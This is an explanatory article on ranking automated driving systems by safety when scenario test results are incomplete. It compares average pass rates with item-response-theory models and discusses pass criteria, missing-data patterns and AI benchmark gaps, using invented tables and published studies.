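# Ranking Systems by Safety from Incomplete Scenario Tests: Latent-Trait Models and Average Pass Rates

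## What scenario tests produce and how they become a ranking

Scenario-based testing assesses the safety of an automated system by putting it into defined situations and recording whether it handles each one. Engineers have developed it furthest for automated driving, where a scenario might be a pedestrian stepping onto an unlit road or a car swerving into the lane ahead. Developers use such tests to find faults before release, and approval authorities use them to help decide whether a vehicle may go on the market. People also want to compare systems' results to learn which system is safest. If every system had run the same scenarios, they could rank the systems by number of passes. In practice the sets overlap only in part, and some scenarios are much harder than others, so a high pass rate may reflect a safe system or an easy test.

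### Why testers use scenarios as well as miles

The most direct measure of driving safety is the number of crashes per kilometre on real roads. Developers of driver-assistance systems relied on long test drives, but Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, considered that approach economically unacceptable for higher levels of automation. The distances required are long because serious crashes are rare. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's rules for approving driverless vehicles, gives an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. At an average of 50 km/h, a vehicle that just met this target would cover 500 million kilometres for each death, and a developer would need many times that distance to distinguish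 it from a slightly worse one. De Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, put the necessary distance on the order of billions of kilometres.

Scenarios shorten testing by going straight to the difficult moments. On public roads, most driving is uneventful and testers can't control the traffic. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with short critical scenarios run on closed courses or in simulators. Testers can direct the other vehicles on a closed course, and in a simulator they can also choose the map and weather and create situations that would be too dangerous with real people.

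A list of scenarios still cannot give a crash rate, because it contains only what its writers thought of. Failures also occur in ordinary situations. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, cite a finding that over 90% of autonomous-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They therefore propose two tests. One resembles a driving-licence exam and uses predefined scenarios, both ordinary and risky. The other simulates everyday traffic, makes dangerous events more frequent than in reality, and corrects for this statistically to estimate a crash rate.

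Regulators also want more than one kind of evidence. EU rules require a manufacturer to show that its system poses no more risk than human driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*). In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved global rules that require manufacturers to use simulation, track testing and real-world trials (UN News, 2026, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*). The UN Regulation was not yet final on 30 July, when the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object. According to a session record on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the drafts rely more on safety management, a reasoned safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. A ranking built from scenario results therefore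 uses only part of the evidence an authority has about a vehicle.

### From a general situation to a single run

"A car cuts in on the motorway" is too vague to test. Menzel and colleagues described three levels of detail for turning such a phrase into a test. A functional scenario is a description in words. A logical scenario replaces the words with measurable quantities and gives each a range, and sometimes a probability distribution. A concrete scenario fixes one value for every quantity, and it is the only kind a vehicle can run. Engineers still use these levels. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) reports that a car manufacturer started from a UN regulation and specified logical scenarios for an automated lane-keeping system.

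In the logical scenario for the cut-in, the automated vehicle might travel at 60 to 120 km/h and the other car at 40 to 100 km/h, with a gap of 5 to 60 metres between them when the other car cuts in. One concrete scenario has the automated vehicle at 100 km/h, the other car at 60 km/h and a gap of 20 metres. Because the ranges are continuous, there are infinitely many concrete scenarios, and somebody has to choose which ones to run.

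A run also needs a rule for passing. The standard ISO/PAS 21448, which *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) follows, defines a test case as a scenario together with pass/fail criteria. The EU's criterion for cut-ins uses the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. The vehicle must avoid a crash whenever the time to collision at the cut-in is above

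v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v is the closing speed, β the strongest braking the rule assumes (6 m/s² for most vehicles), ρ the 0.1 seconds allowed for starting to brake, and τ the 0.3 seconds the brakes take to reach full force. In the concrete scenario above the closing speed is 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s, which gives a threshold of 1.18 seconds. The actual time to collision is 20/11.1, or 1.8 seconds, so a vehicle that hits the other car fails. With a gap of 10 metres the time would be 0.9 seconds, and the rule would no longer demand that the vehicle avoid the crash. For a vehicle with standing passengers, which cannot brake so hard, the threshold at the same closing speed rises to 2.47 seconds.

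Two test bodies that both report results for "motorway cut-in" may have set tasks of very different difficulty. At this closing speed, gaps of 50 metres and 14 metres both fall within the requirement, but the wider gap leaves 4.5 seconds and the narrower one 1.3.

### The operational design domain

Manufacturers design each automated driving system for a limited set of conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD). These conditions cover the type of road, the area, the top speed, the time of day and the weather. One system's ODD may be a few city districts in dry weather, while another's may be a fixed motorway route between two depots.

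The ODD determines which scenarios apply. The manufacturer defines the ODD and has to justify it to the authority. If a listed scenario falls outside the ODD, EU rules exclude it from the assessment. Automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself, is an extreme case. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) caps its speed at 30 km/h, so motorway cut-in scenarios don't apply to it. Ciuffo and colleagues note that when a manufacturer expands the ODD by adding a location, the authority has to amend the approval, and further tests may follow.

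### The results table

Testers can collect the outcomes in a results table, with a row for each system and a column for each scenario. A trial is one run of one system in one scenario, and it ends in a pass or a fail. Modern driving software can behave differently from one run to the next, so a single trial per cell reveals little, and testers usually run several. The table below uses invented data. Each cell gives passes out of trials, and a dash marks a scenario that the system never ran.

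| System | Lead car brakes | Motorway cut-in | Pedestrian by day | Pedestrian at night | Cyclist from behind a van | Average pass rate | Pooled pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20/20 | 19/20 | 18/20 | – | – | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| B | 20/20 | 18/20 | 18/20 | 14/20 | 12/20 | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| C | – | – | 19/20 | 16/20 | 13/20 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| D | 98/100 | – | 16/20 | 10/20 | – | 76.0% | 88.6% |

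Coverage is the share of cells that hold any result, here 14 out of 20, or 70%. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026), a simulation study of rankings from incomplete tests, defines the term this way. Specialists in driving safety often use it differently. De Gelder and colleagues, for example, use it to mean the extent to which a set of scenarios spans the ODD. Even a full table can omit half of the situations that a vehicle will meet.

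The average pass rate is the mean of a system's pass rates over the scenarios it ran, with each scenario counting equally. System D passed 98%, 80% and 50% of its trials in three scenarios, so its average is 76%. The pooled pass rate is a system's total passes divided by its total trials, which for D is 124 out of 140, or 88.6%. The pooled rate is higher because 100 of D's 140 trials were in its easiest scenario. D ranks last of the four systems by average pass rate but second by pooled pass rate.

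Neither figure is enough to rank B against C. C passed more often than B in all three scenarios that both systems ran, but the margins were small enough to be due to chance. B still has the higher average because it also ran the two scenarios on the left of the table, where it passed 38 of 40 trials.

### Why cells are empty or uneven

Many of the gaps exist because physical tests are expensive. A track test needs a closed course, a crew and equipment, whereas a simulator can repeat a scenario thousands of times at little extra cost. The EU rules still require authorities to conduct or witness some physical tests. The resulting table often has very many trials in some cells and few or none in others. Evaluators of AI models face a similar constraint. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, describes the same kind of table, with models as rows and questions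 or tasks as columns, and lists limited computing power as one reason for its gaps.

More cells are left empty because systems have different ODDs and because separate bodies do the testing. Under the EU rules, each approval authority may decide how many tests to conduct or witness, and which ones, and may ask for scenarios beyond the standard list. Two vehicles approved by different authorities can therefore be tested on different scenarios. No common programme fills the gaps afterwards. Liu and colleagues found no systematic programme for testing autonomous vehicles, especially not one run by third parties.

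New scenarios are also added over time. The EU's valet-parking scenarios date from March 2026, so a system that went through approval in 2023 has no results for them unless somebody retests it. LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems for AI models, also keeps growing. The Stanford AIMS Lab reports that its table of 72 models and 1,055 problems is 88.8% full, because testers ran the older models on earlier sets of 713 or 880 problems. Newer models tend to be more capable, so which results are missing is related to ability.

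The last common cause of missing results is that developers choose which internal results to publish. Liu and colleagues describe these disclosures as limited so far, with details of the test procedures mostly unavailable. Kang points out that published evaluations of driving systems often cover different subsets of driving conditions, and that which conditions are covered may depend on a system's strengths or its developer's incentives. Public reporting requirements help only a little. In California, companies must report each disengagement, which occurs when the automated system gives up control or a person takes over. Kang notes that these reports include circumstances, locations and miles driven, but that the systems in them did not face identical scenarios. Missing results harm a ranking more when they depend on difficulty or expected success than when they are missing by chance.

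### Two ways to rank

The simpler method sorts the systems by average pass rate. It treats all scenarios as equally hard, so a 90% pass rate counts the same whether the scenarios involved a braking car ahead or a cyclist hidden by a van. Its main advantage is that anyone can check the arithmetic, and every figure is an observed pass rate.

The alternative is a latent-trait model, which estimates the difficulty of each scenario and the safety of each system together, from the same table. In the invented example, System B ran all five scenarios, and its pass rate falls from 100% in the first column to 60% in the last. This suggests that the right-hand scenarios are hard, as do the results of C and D. The model therefore gives C credit for having run only the harder scenarios and adjusts for the fact that A never ran the two hardest. The adjustment works only if enough systems share enough scenarios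 to link the results across the table, and if a single scale of safety describes all the systems reasonably well.

The method comes from educational testing, where it is usually called item response theory. Examiners there have long needed to compare students who took different tests. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch and the American psychometrician Frederic Lord independently developed the method's main forms in the 1950s and 1960s. Lord and Melvin Novick's 1968 textbook became a standard reference, and Kang still cites it for the model he applies to driving systems.

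An evaluator who wants a ranking that others can trust first decides what "safer" should mean, including how much an everyday situation should count against one that a driver meets once in a lifetime. The evaluator then finds out which systems ran which scenarios and why some runs are missing. The next step is to rank the systems by average pass rate, correct that average where possible, and fit a latent-trait model to the same results. Experiments with a known true order indicate how far to trust each ranking, and checks on the data indicate whether a single safety scale fits them. Two public bodies tried latent-trait ratings and decided against them, for reasons that bear on whether such a ranking is usable outside research. The evaluator can then estimate the uncertainty in each ranking, choose the next tests to run, and decide which ranking to publish.

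## Deciding what "safer" should mean

Two evaluators can read the same complete results table without error and still disagree about which system is safer, because one system does better in some scenarios and the other does better in the rest. Their order then depends on how much each scenario counts. Every ranking method weights the scenarios in some way, so an evaluator who chooses the method first adopts its weights without examining them. Choosing the weights after seeing the results often lets the evaluator choose the winner too. Evaluators therefore have to decide what "safer" means, including how much each scenario counts, before they choose a method or see the results.

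### Three possible targets

The simplest target is mean performance over a fixed scenario set. The evaluator publishes a list of n scenarios and gives each the same weight. If a system fails scenario s with probability pₛ, its mean performance is

(1/n) × Σ (1 − pₛ)

where Σ stands for a sum over the list. The average pass rate estimates this quantity directly. It needs no traffic data, but it describes the list and nothing beyond it. If the writers of the list add three more pedestrian scenarios, systems that are good with pedestrians move up.

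Another possible target is the latent safety score, θ. A latent-trait model assumes that systems differ along a single scale, and that a system higher on the scale is more likely to pass each scenario. A system's θ is its position on this scale. The scale has no physical unit, so a score of 1.5 does not correspond to any number of crashes.

The most ambitious target is expected harm in real use:

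Σ fₛ × pₛ × cₛ

Here fₛ is how often the system meets scenario s, for example per hour of driving, and cₛ is the severity of a failure, measured in a unit such as injuries or money. Exposure weighting means weighting each scenario by fₛ. Expected harm is closest to what passengers and regulators care about, but it is also the hardest to estimate, because a scenario test measures only pₛ and the evaluator has to get fₛ and cₛ from other sources.

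These targets can rank the same two systems in opposite orders. Suppose System P almost never fails a motorway cut-in but is poor at noticing pedestrians at night, while System Q is somewhat worse at cut-ins but much better at noticing pedestrians at night.

| | P | Q | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails cut-ins | 0.1% | 0.5% | P |
| Fails night-pedestrian runs | 30% | 10% | Q |
| Average pass rate, equal weights | 84.95% | 94.75% | Q |
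| Failures per 100 encounters, if 99% are cut-ins | 0.40 | 0.60 | P |
| The same, with a pedestrian failure counting ten times | 3.10 | 1.50 | Q |

The fourth row weights failure rates by exposure, which gives P 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 30, or 0.40 failures per 100 encounters. P's weakness with pedestrians matters less here because it seldom meets one. The last row multiplies the pedestrian term by ten, since hitting a pedestrian is usually worse than a bump between cars, and Q ranks first again.

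Neither lead is robust. If pedestrian and cut-in failures are equally severe, P and Q tie when pedestrians make up about 2% of encounters instead of 1%. If pedestrians make up 1%, the systems tie when a pedestrian failure counts about twice as much as a cut-in failure. An evaluator who says P is safer therefore relies on a traffic estimate that must be right to within a percentage point and on a judgement about severity that reasonable people would dispute. Fitting a Rasch model does not avoid these assumptions, because on complete data with equal numbers of trials it ranks systems in the same order as their average pass rates.

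### Rules that must hold and rates that must stay low

All three targets also depend on what counts as a failure. Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, distinguished two types of criteria while working on a British scenario database intended for vehicle approval.

A prescriptive rule must never be broken. Their main example is that a vehicle must not collide with anything when all other road users behave reasonably. The EU's cut-in rule works the same way. A single violation reveals a design flaw, and under their scheme the whole system fails. An average can hide such a flaw, since a system that breaks the rule once in 1,000 runs still has a pass rate of 99.9%. An evaluator who wants to enforce prescriptive rules should rank only the systems that meet them.

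A risk-based criterion covers outcomes that must not happen too often. Even a good driver will sometimes hit a car that runs a red light, or leave too small a gap in order to avoid something worse. Myers and Saigol give each run a severity level and base the verdict on how often each level occurs over many runs. They considered requiring a vehicle to do at least as well as a reference driver in every scenario, but rejected this because the regulator would have to build and verify that driver, and developers might have to copy it.

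The acceptable share of runs that end in a given outcome is the tolerable rate of that outcome divided by the rate at which the scenario occurs. Suppose a regulator tolerates one fatal crash in ten million hours from a given scenario. If a vehicle meets that scenario once an hour, the acceptable share is one run in ten million. If it meets the scenario once in 1,000 hours, the acceptable share is one run in 10,000. The limit applies to each scenario separately, so the total risk allowed grows with the number of scenarios on the list.

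A single run can't settle whether a system meets such a limit, because a bad system will usually pass and a good one will occasionally fail. Myers and Saigol took a limit of one failure in ten million runs and imagined a simulator completing ten million runs without any. That wouldn't demonstrate safety, since a system exactly at the limit would have a 37% chance of doing the same. Reaching 95% confidence would take about 30 million runs without a failure, compared with 30,000 for the scenario that occurs once in 1,000 hours. Two failures in ten million runs wouldn't prove the system unsafe either, since a system at the limit would have two or more in about 26% of such series. The regulator therefore has to decide whether to require proof that a vehicle is safe or proof that it is unsafe. The first requires enormous test series even for very good vehicles, and the second lets some vehicles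 that exceed the limit pass.

### From passed scenarios to remaining risk

Scenario results alone do not give a crash rate. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, tried to connect the two. They define the probability of failure per scenario as the chance that a system fails a scenario drawn at random from those it would meet in use. After dividing all possible situations into groups, they calculate it as

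Σ qᵢ × pᵢ

where qᵢ is the share of real encounters that fall in group i and pᵢ is the probability of failure within that group. The figures of 0.40 and 0.60 failures per 100 encounters for P and Q are probabilities of this kind. Severity enters only through the definition of failure, which the assessor can set at a near miss, a crash or a death.

Covering many scenarios is not enough, because risk in the formula depends on how often the failing ones occur. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of normal operation. Removing twenty of them prevents one failure every 250 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents fifty times as many. Yet a scenario list full of rare situations could show a larger improvement from the twenty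 repairs.

Both inputs to the formula are hard to obtain. The shares qᵢ differ between places and change as roads and traffic change. The probabilities pᵢ are difficult to estimate because testers rarely choose concrete scenarios in proportion to real traffic. They favour the short gaps and high speeds that are likely to cause trouble, so the raw failure rate in "motorway cut-in" will usually be higher than the rate for ordinary cut-ins. Testers can correct for this only if they know how much more often each hard case appears in the test than in real traffic.

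Simulation adds its own error. In an illustration by Zhao and colleagues, a vehicle has near misses in 17 of 500 road scenarios (3.4%) but in 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). Running more simulations reduces the random error in the simulated rate, but not any bias from the simulator.

### How actual schemes choose

The most detailed recent example comes from Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility for automated vehicles. Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, and reported two results without combining them.

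The first was a set of 14 competencies, such as responding to a cut-in or merging into a roundabout. The 783 test cases excluded any that were trivial or impossible to survive, and each was run three times. A single collision in any run meant failing the competency. Autoware.Universe passed 6 of the 14. This strict rule suits a licence exam, which has to establish that a driver has each skill, but it ignores how often the system collides. Autoware.Universe failed both the unprotected left turn, where it collided in 2.56% of tests, and the pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, where it collided in 78.79%. Its average pass rate, with each competency weighted equally, would have been 79%, whereas the share of competencies it passed was 43%.

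The count can also stay at six while the individual results change. Liu and colleagues reported six passes in the 2025 version of the assessment too, but in a different set of scenarios. That year, Autoware.Universe failed the cut-in and the drifting car from the next lane, and passed the unprotected left turn and the roundabout merge. In 2026, all four results were reversed. The test cases had also changed, with cut-in cases falling from 46 to 36 and left-turn cases rising from 53 to 91. When one collision decides a verdict, the choice of cases can greatly affect it.

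The other result was a crash rate. The researchers ran the system on about 3,500 laps of a simulated Mcity, among virtual drivers who made dangerous mistakes far more often than real ones. They then weighted each lap by its probability in natural traffic divided by its probability in the test. If a lap was 100 times as likely in the test as in natural traffic, a crash on it counted as one hundredth of a crash. The estimated rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or one every 330 miles. The rate for human drivers in Michigan was 3.00 × 10⁻⁶, or one every 330,000 miles.

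Liu and colleagues wanted both results because a driver can be unsafe in ways that a predefined scenario does not reveal. A cut-in test begins when the other car starts to move over, so it measures how well the system reacts but not whether it tends to linger in blind spots, where cut-ins are more likely. In terms of expected harm, fₛ depends partly on the system's own driving. Letting the system complete whole laps captures this dependence, which multiplying scenario failure rates by a common table of frequencies would miss.

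The crash rate has limits too. The tests bypassed the vehicle's perception and gave the software the true position of every object, so the rate excludes crashes caused by failing to detect an object. The researchers had also tuned the simulated drivers' errors to crash records, so the close match between simulated and real human crash rates is weaker evidence that the simulation is realistic.

A target that counts only the hazards a system avoids will rank an overcautious system too high. Liu and colleagues found that Autoware.Universe passed the cut-in competency but overreacted in 81% of cases. They point out that braking harder or earlier than other drivers expect may cause rear-end crashes.

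Some schemes combine scenarios, so they need weights. Di Lillo, Triscari and colleagues (2024), in *Performance assessment of ADAS in a representative subset of critical traffic situations*, tested automatic emergency braking in 13 cars on a German track, for the reinsurance company Swiss Re and Stanford University. They chose scenarios by both frequency and severity, because they thought that choosing mainly by frequency, as they say Europe's consumer test programme does, leaves out rarer, more serious collisions. They calculated two scores, one estimating the share of collisions that a car's braking would prevent and the other estimating how much it would reduce the force of impacts. With EU accident weights, two of the cars prevented the same small share of collisions with other cars, but one reduced the force of impacts about ten times as much as the other.

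The researchers also weighted the same track results by EU and then by US accident statistics, giving a real version of the P and Q example. In the scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists, the car labelled ID 9 ranked second of 13 for collisions prevented under EU weights and eighth under US weights, while ID 4 moved from eighth to second. A prototype that relied on lidar, a laser sensor, came first both times, but this finding calls for some caution because Luminar, a lidar manufacturer, funded the study. The team ran each setting only once, so it could not test whether differences were due to chance. The weights come from Swiss Re's own models and accident data, so outsiders cannot fully check them.

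*A Scenario-Based Test Selection and Scoring Methodology* (O'Malley, Wishart and colleagues, 2024) goes further by merging driving scores into a single number. Its scheme, developed for a safety framework in Arizona, generates scenarios partly at random and filters them by relevance to the vehicle's operational design domain. The filter keeps irrelevant scenarios from affecting the result, but it also means that vehicles with different domains may be scored on different tests.

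### What a latent safety score offers

The main argument for a latent safety score is that it can compare systems that have faced different tests. At Mcity, Liu and colleagues also ran a Tesla on the physical track through ten cases from two scenarios, a car turning left across its path and a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. It passed all ten. A 100% pass rate over two scenarios would normally mean little, but these were among the three in which Autoware.Universe collided most often. A latent-trait model would account for that difficulty, which an average ignores, provided that enough other systems had run the same scenarios to establish that they were hard.

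A latent score can also spread out systems that cluster near a perfect pass rate. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted a two-parameter model to six sets of safety tests for AI language models. On one set, 67 of 77 models responded safely to more than 95% of 1,000 prompts, yet their latent scores ran from 1.19 to 6.06. This advantage is smaller than it looks, because counting failures instead of passes also makes the differences clear. Pass rates of 95.7% and 99.9% correspond to 43 unsafe responses and one. Latent scores and pass rates also ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97 on every set.

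A stronger argument is that the choice of weights does not affect the ranking if one scale describes all the systems. A system with a higher θ is then less likely to fail in each scenario, so it causes less expected harm whatever the frequencies and severities, as long as its failures are no worse and it meets hazards no more often. P and Q do not fit this description. P is better at cut-ins and Q is better with pedestrians, but a model with a single scale has to place one of them ahead in both. The choice of target matters most where systems have different strengths, which is also where a single latent score is least accurate. Spagliardi and colleagues similarly warn that different safety tests for AI models concern different harms and do not measure one underlying competence.

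Even when the scale fits, the score does not measure a system's crash rate. Suppose that two systems differ by one unit of θ. In a scenario that both nearly always pass, the better system might fail once in 1,000 runs and the other three times. In a scenario of medium difficulty, they might fail 30 and 50 times in 100. The number of people the better system would spare from harm depends on how often each scenario occurs and how severe the harm can be, and θ includes neither. The two-parameter model gives more weight to scenarios that separate good systems from bad ones more sharply, even though such scenarios may be rare and harmless. Kang reports that a latent-trait model recovers the true ranking in simulations, but that ranking is based on an assumed latent ability, not on a number of crashes.

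An evaluator who wants to rank by expected harm can still use the model to estimate each system's failure probability in every scenario, including those it never ran, and then multiply these probabilities by the scenarios' frequency and severity. The result is in units of harm, and anyone can inspect the weights. For scenarios that a system ran many times, the observed failure rate is the better figure to use because it does not depend on the single-scale assumption.

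## Checking which systems were tested in which scenarios, and why

After deciding what "safer" means, the evaluator should check the results table. Two cells in the same column may record different tests, and a cell may be empty because the system would have failed. Neither problem is visible in the numbers, and a ranking method will still produce a ranking from a flawed table.

### Whether the filled cells are comparable

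One product name can cover several systems. Euro NCAP, Europe's consumer test programme, graded the assisted driving of BYD's Atto 3 in 2024. According to Euro NCAP's *BYD improves Assisted Driving system*, BYD responded with a software update for existing cars and a new system for the 2025 model year, which reached the grade "Good". A result for "the Atto 3" may belong to any of these three systems. AI models can also change while keeping the same name. The Stanford AIMS Lab cites a study in which GPT-4's accuracy on certain tasks fell from 84% to 51% within three months. It adds that a row for an AI agent has to list both the model and its scaffold, the surrounding software that handles tools and errors, because the same model performs very differently in different scaffolds.

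The pass criterion can change the order of the systems. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024) tested four simulated drivers on 362 cut-ins recorded on German motorways, varying the following distance. One driver followed the braking rule in the UN regulation on automated lane keeping. It ranked second when failure meant a collision, failing 9.6% of 3,620 runs. It ranked last, failing 62%, when failure meant that the time to collision dropped below one second. This driver starts to brake only when the time to collision is already short, so it often avoids the crash narrowly.

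Scenario parameters also matter. When the researchers replaced the recorded lane changes with instantaneous ones, many previously non-critical runs became critical because the drivers had less time to react. Robot tests show a more extreme effect. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied three robot-control models that succeed more than 90% of the time on standard tasks, such as putting a bottle in a basket. When they moved the objects, two of the models' success rates fell to zero on one group of tasks, while the third's fell to 38%.

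The evaluator also needs to know where each run took place and how many runs each cell contains. The Mcity simulations bypassed perception, so their results don't belong in the same column as results from track runs in which a car must detect a pedestrian with its own sensors. One pass in one run is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true pass rate as low as 5%, whereas 20 passes in 20 runs rule out a rate below 86%. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) notes that scores on AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, can shift by one to three points between runs because of random variation, and by more than five points when the test software changes.

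If two cells record different tests, the evaluator can split the row or column. Splitting removes the false comparison but leaves the table with more gaps and fewer shared scenarios.

Some public records resemble results tables but lack trial counts. The Stanford AIMS Lab says California's reports contain over 15,000 disengagements and suggests that tables of manufacturers by incident type can serve as results tables. Such a table shows how many times a system disengaged in each kind of situation, but not how many times it met that situation. A company with no pedestrian disengagements may have an excellent system, or it may drive where few people walk. Dividing by miles driven does not solve this, because 10,000 miles in a quiet suburb is a different test from 10,000 miles in a busy city centre. Disengagement counts also depend on the test driver, since a cautious driver takes over sooner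 than a relaxed one.

### A test of 36 cars

A large Chinese test of driver-assistance systems raised many of these questions. Dongchedi, a car platform backed by ByteDance, ran the test with the state broadcaster CCTV, according to TechNode's *Tesla tops China state broadcaster driver assistance test* (2025). Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) reported that the testers closed a motorway and put 36 cars through six scenarios. These included a stopped car that became visible only when the vehicle ahead swerved away, a truck jutting into the lane beside night-time roadworks, an aggressive merge, and a boar running across the road.

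A full table of cars and scenarios would have had 216 cells. ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi's ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025) gives the number of highway tests as 183. If each test was a single run by one car in one scenario, 33 cells were empty and coverage was 85%. Electrek gives two reasons for the gaps. Some cars were too damaged to continue, including a Mercedes that broke its radar sensor when it hit the boar. For some of the harder scenarios, the testers kept only each brand's best performer.

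The pass counts therefore have different denominators. Among three Aito cars, the M9 passed three of six scenarios, the M8 one of six and the M7 two of five. If the M7 had run the missing scenario, its pass rate would have changed from 40% to 33% with a fail or 50% with a pass, and a pass would have tied it with the M9.

Even the complete rows are hard to interpret because each car drove each scenario only once. The Tesla Model X and Model 3 each passed five of six scenarios, but the Model X drove into roadworks and the Model 3 hit the boar. According to Electrek, they had the same system, though possibly in different software versions, so we cannot tell whether a software difference or luck explains the different failures. The results also cannot rank the 15 models that, according to Bridging News, passed no highway scenario.

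Dongchedi also ran 26 cars through nine urban scenarios, and Electrek's *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands* describes several outcomes that were hard to score. One car avoided a crash at a roundabout only because it got confused and stopped at the entrance. A Model 3 avoided one by driving into the lane for bicycles and pedestrians, and then had a second try. Some cars never reached the scenario in which children run into the road, because they couldn't manage a sharp turn on the way there. If the evaluator leaves those results blank, the cars' averages don't drop, but recording them as failures would imply that the cars hit the children, which was never tested. The safest course is to record why each result is missing and publish the ranking calculated both ways.

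### Why the other cells are empty

Statisticians distinguish three types of missing data by what the pattern of empty cells depends on. This classification follows work that Donald Rubin published in 1976.

Results are missing completely at random if the pattern of gaps is unrelated to any outcome, recorded or not. For example, a disk fault might delete runs at random from every system's log. Average pass rates then stay comparable, apart from chance differences, because every system loses easy and hard scenarios alike. Kang points out that comparing averages also requires the gaps to be unrelated to difficulty. A track without floodlights violates this condition because systems tested there skip the harder night scenarios, however well they would have done, and their averages rise.

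Results are missing at random if the pattern of gaps may depend on recorded results and other recorded facts but, once those are taken into account, does not depend on what the missing results would have been. The name is misleading because such gaps can be highly systematic. Dongchedi's selection of each brand's best performer fits the definition if the testers relied only on results they had recorded.

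A selection like this can still distort averages. Suppose two cars from different brands each pass three of the first five scenarios. One is its brand's best, so it goes on to a very hard sixth scenario and fails. Its average drops to 50%, while the other car's stays at 60%. A latent-trait model can correct for this because the table includes the results that determined the selection and shows that most cars tested in the sixth scenario failed it.

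Results are missing not at random if which results are missing depends on the unseen outcomes, even after the analyst accounts for all the recorded data. Suppose a developer privately tests System S in ten scenarios. S passes 95% of runs in five of them but only 55% in the other five, where its sensors have a blind spot, and the developer publishes only the first five. System T passes 80% of runs in all ten scenarios, and its developer publishes everything. S averages 75% over all ten scenarios, below T's 80%, but its published average is 95%.

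A latent-trait model makes the same mistake. S beat T in every scenario with results for both, and T's results give no sign that the withheld scenarios are harder than the rest, so the table contains no evidence of S's weakness. If the developer had instead withheld scenarios that are hard for every system, the model could have used other systems' results to correct for their difficulty. Kang likewise warns that results missing not at random may bias latent-trait models.

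A limited operational design domain can cause the same problem. If a system's domain excludes rain, the reason for the missing rain tests is on record, but the developer may have excluded rain because the system did badly in it. A model that predicts the system's pass rate in rain from its results in dry weather will then overestimate it. The evaluator can avoid this prediction by ranking systems only in conditions that all of them were designed for.

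The Stanford AIMS Lab lists common patterns in AI testing, including older models with fewer results, closed models that outsiders cannot run locally, and models that nobody tests where they are likely to do badly. It considers all of these to violate the missing-at-random assumption. The lab is right about tests that developers skip because they expect a bad result, but gaps due to age need not violate the assumption, because a model's release date is on record and an analysis can include it.

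The evaluator can't tell from the table alone whether the gaps depend on the missing outcomes, since checking would require those outcomes. That takes outside evidence, such as a list of planned scenarios dated before testing began, or new runs in a random sample of the empty cells. Without such evidence, the evaluator can still calculate the lowest and highest averages S could have. If S had failed every run in its five unpublished scenarios, its average over all ten would be 47.5%, and if it had passed every run, 97.5%. T's 80% lies between these figures, so the published results don't show which system has the higher average.

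### Gaps in public AI scores

Published test results for AI models have far more gaps than Dongchedi's table. For BenchPress, a tool that predicts missing benchmark scores, Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected published results for 188 models and 316 benchmarks as of May 2026. They found scores for only 7.6% of the model-benchmark pairs. They describe the gaps as "structured missingness", because popular models have scores on popular benchmarks while most other pairs have none. Newer and older models also often have scores on different benchmarks.

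Many of the scores came from the models' own developers, about half according to one part of the paper and about four-fifths according to another. Where sources disagreed, the researchers gave priority to the release announcement, although they warn that developers' scores may be too favourable. This is defensible for their purpose of predicting roughly where a model will score, but a safety ranking should give priority to independent results.

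The researchers then merged near-duplicates and kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least 8. This left 84 models and 133 benchmarks and raised coverage to 23.3%. Minimums of 20 and 12 would have left 41 models and 69 benchmarks and raised coverage to 47.8%. Neither increase involves any new testing, so a coverage figure is informative only if the evaluator also reports which systems and scenarios the table leaves out.

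### Whether the results link all the systems

Gaps with innocent explanations can still make a comparison impossible. In the invented table below, four systems each ran two of four scenarios.

| System | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 18/20 | 14/20 | – | – |
| F | 16/20 | 10/20 | – | – |
| G | – | – | 17/20 | 12/20 |
| H | – | – | 13/20 | 8/20 |

The evaluator can check whether such a table is connected by drawing a dot for every system and every scenario, then a line from system to scenario for every filled cell. Here, lines connect systems E and F with scenarios 1 and 2, and systems G and H with scenarios 3 and 4. No line joins the two groups, so the table is not connected.

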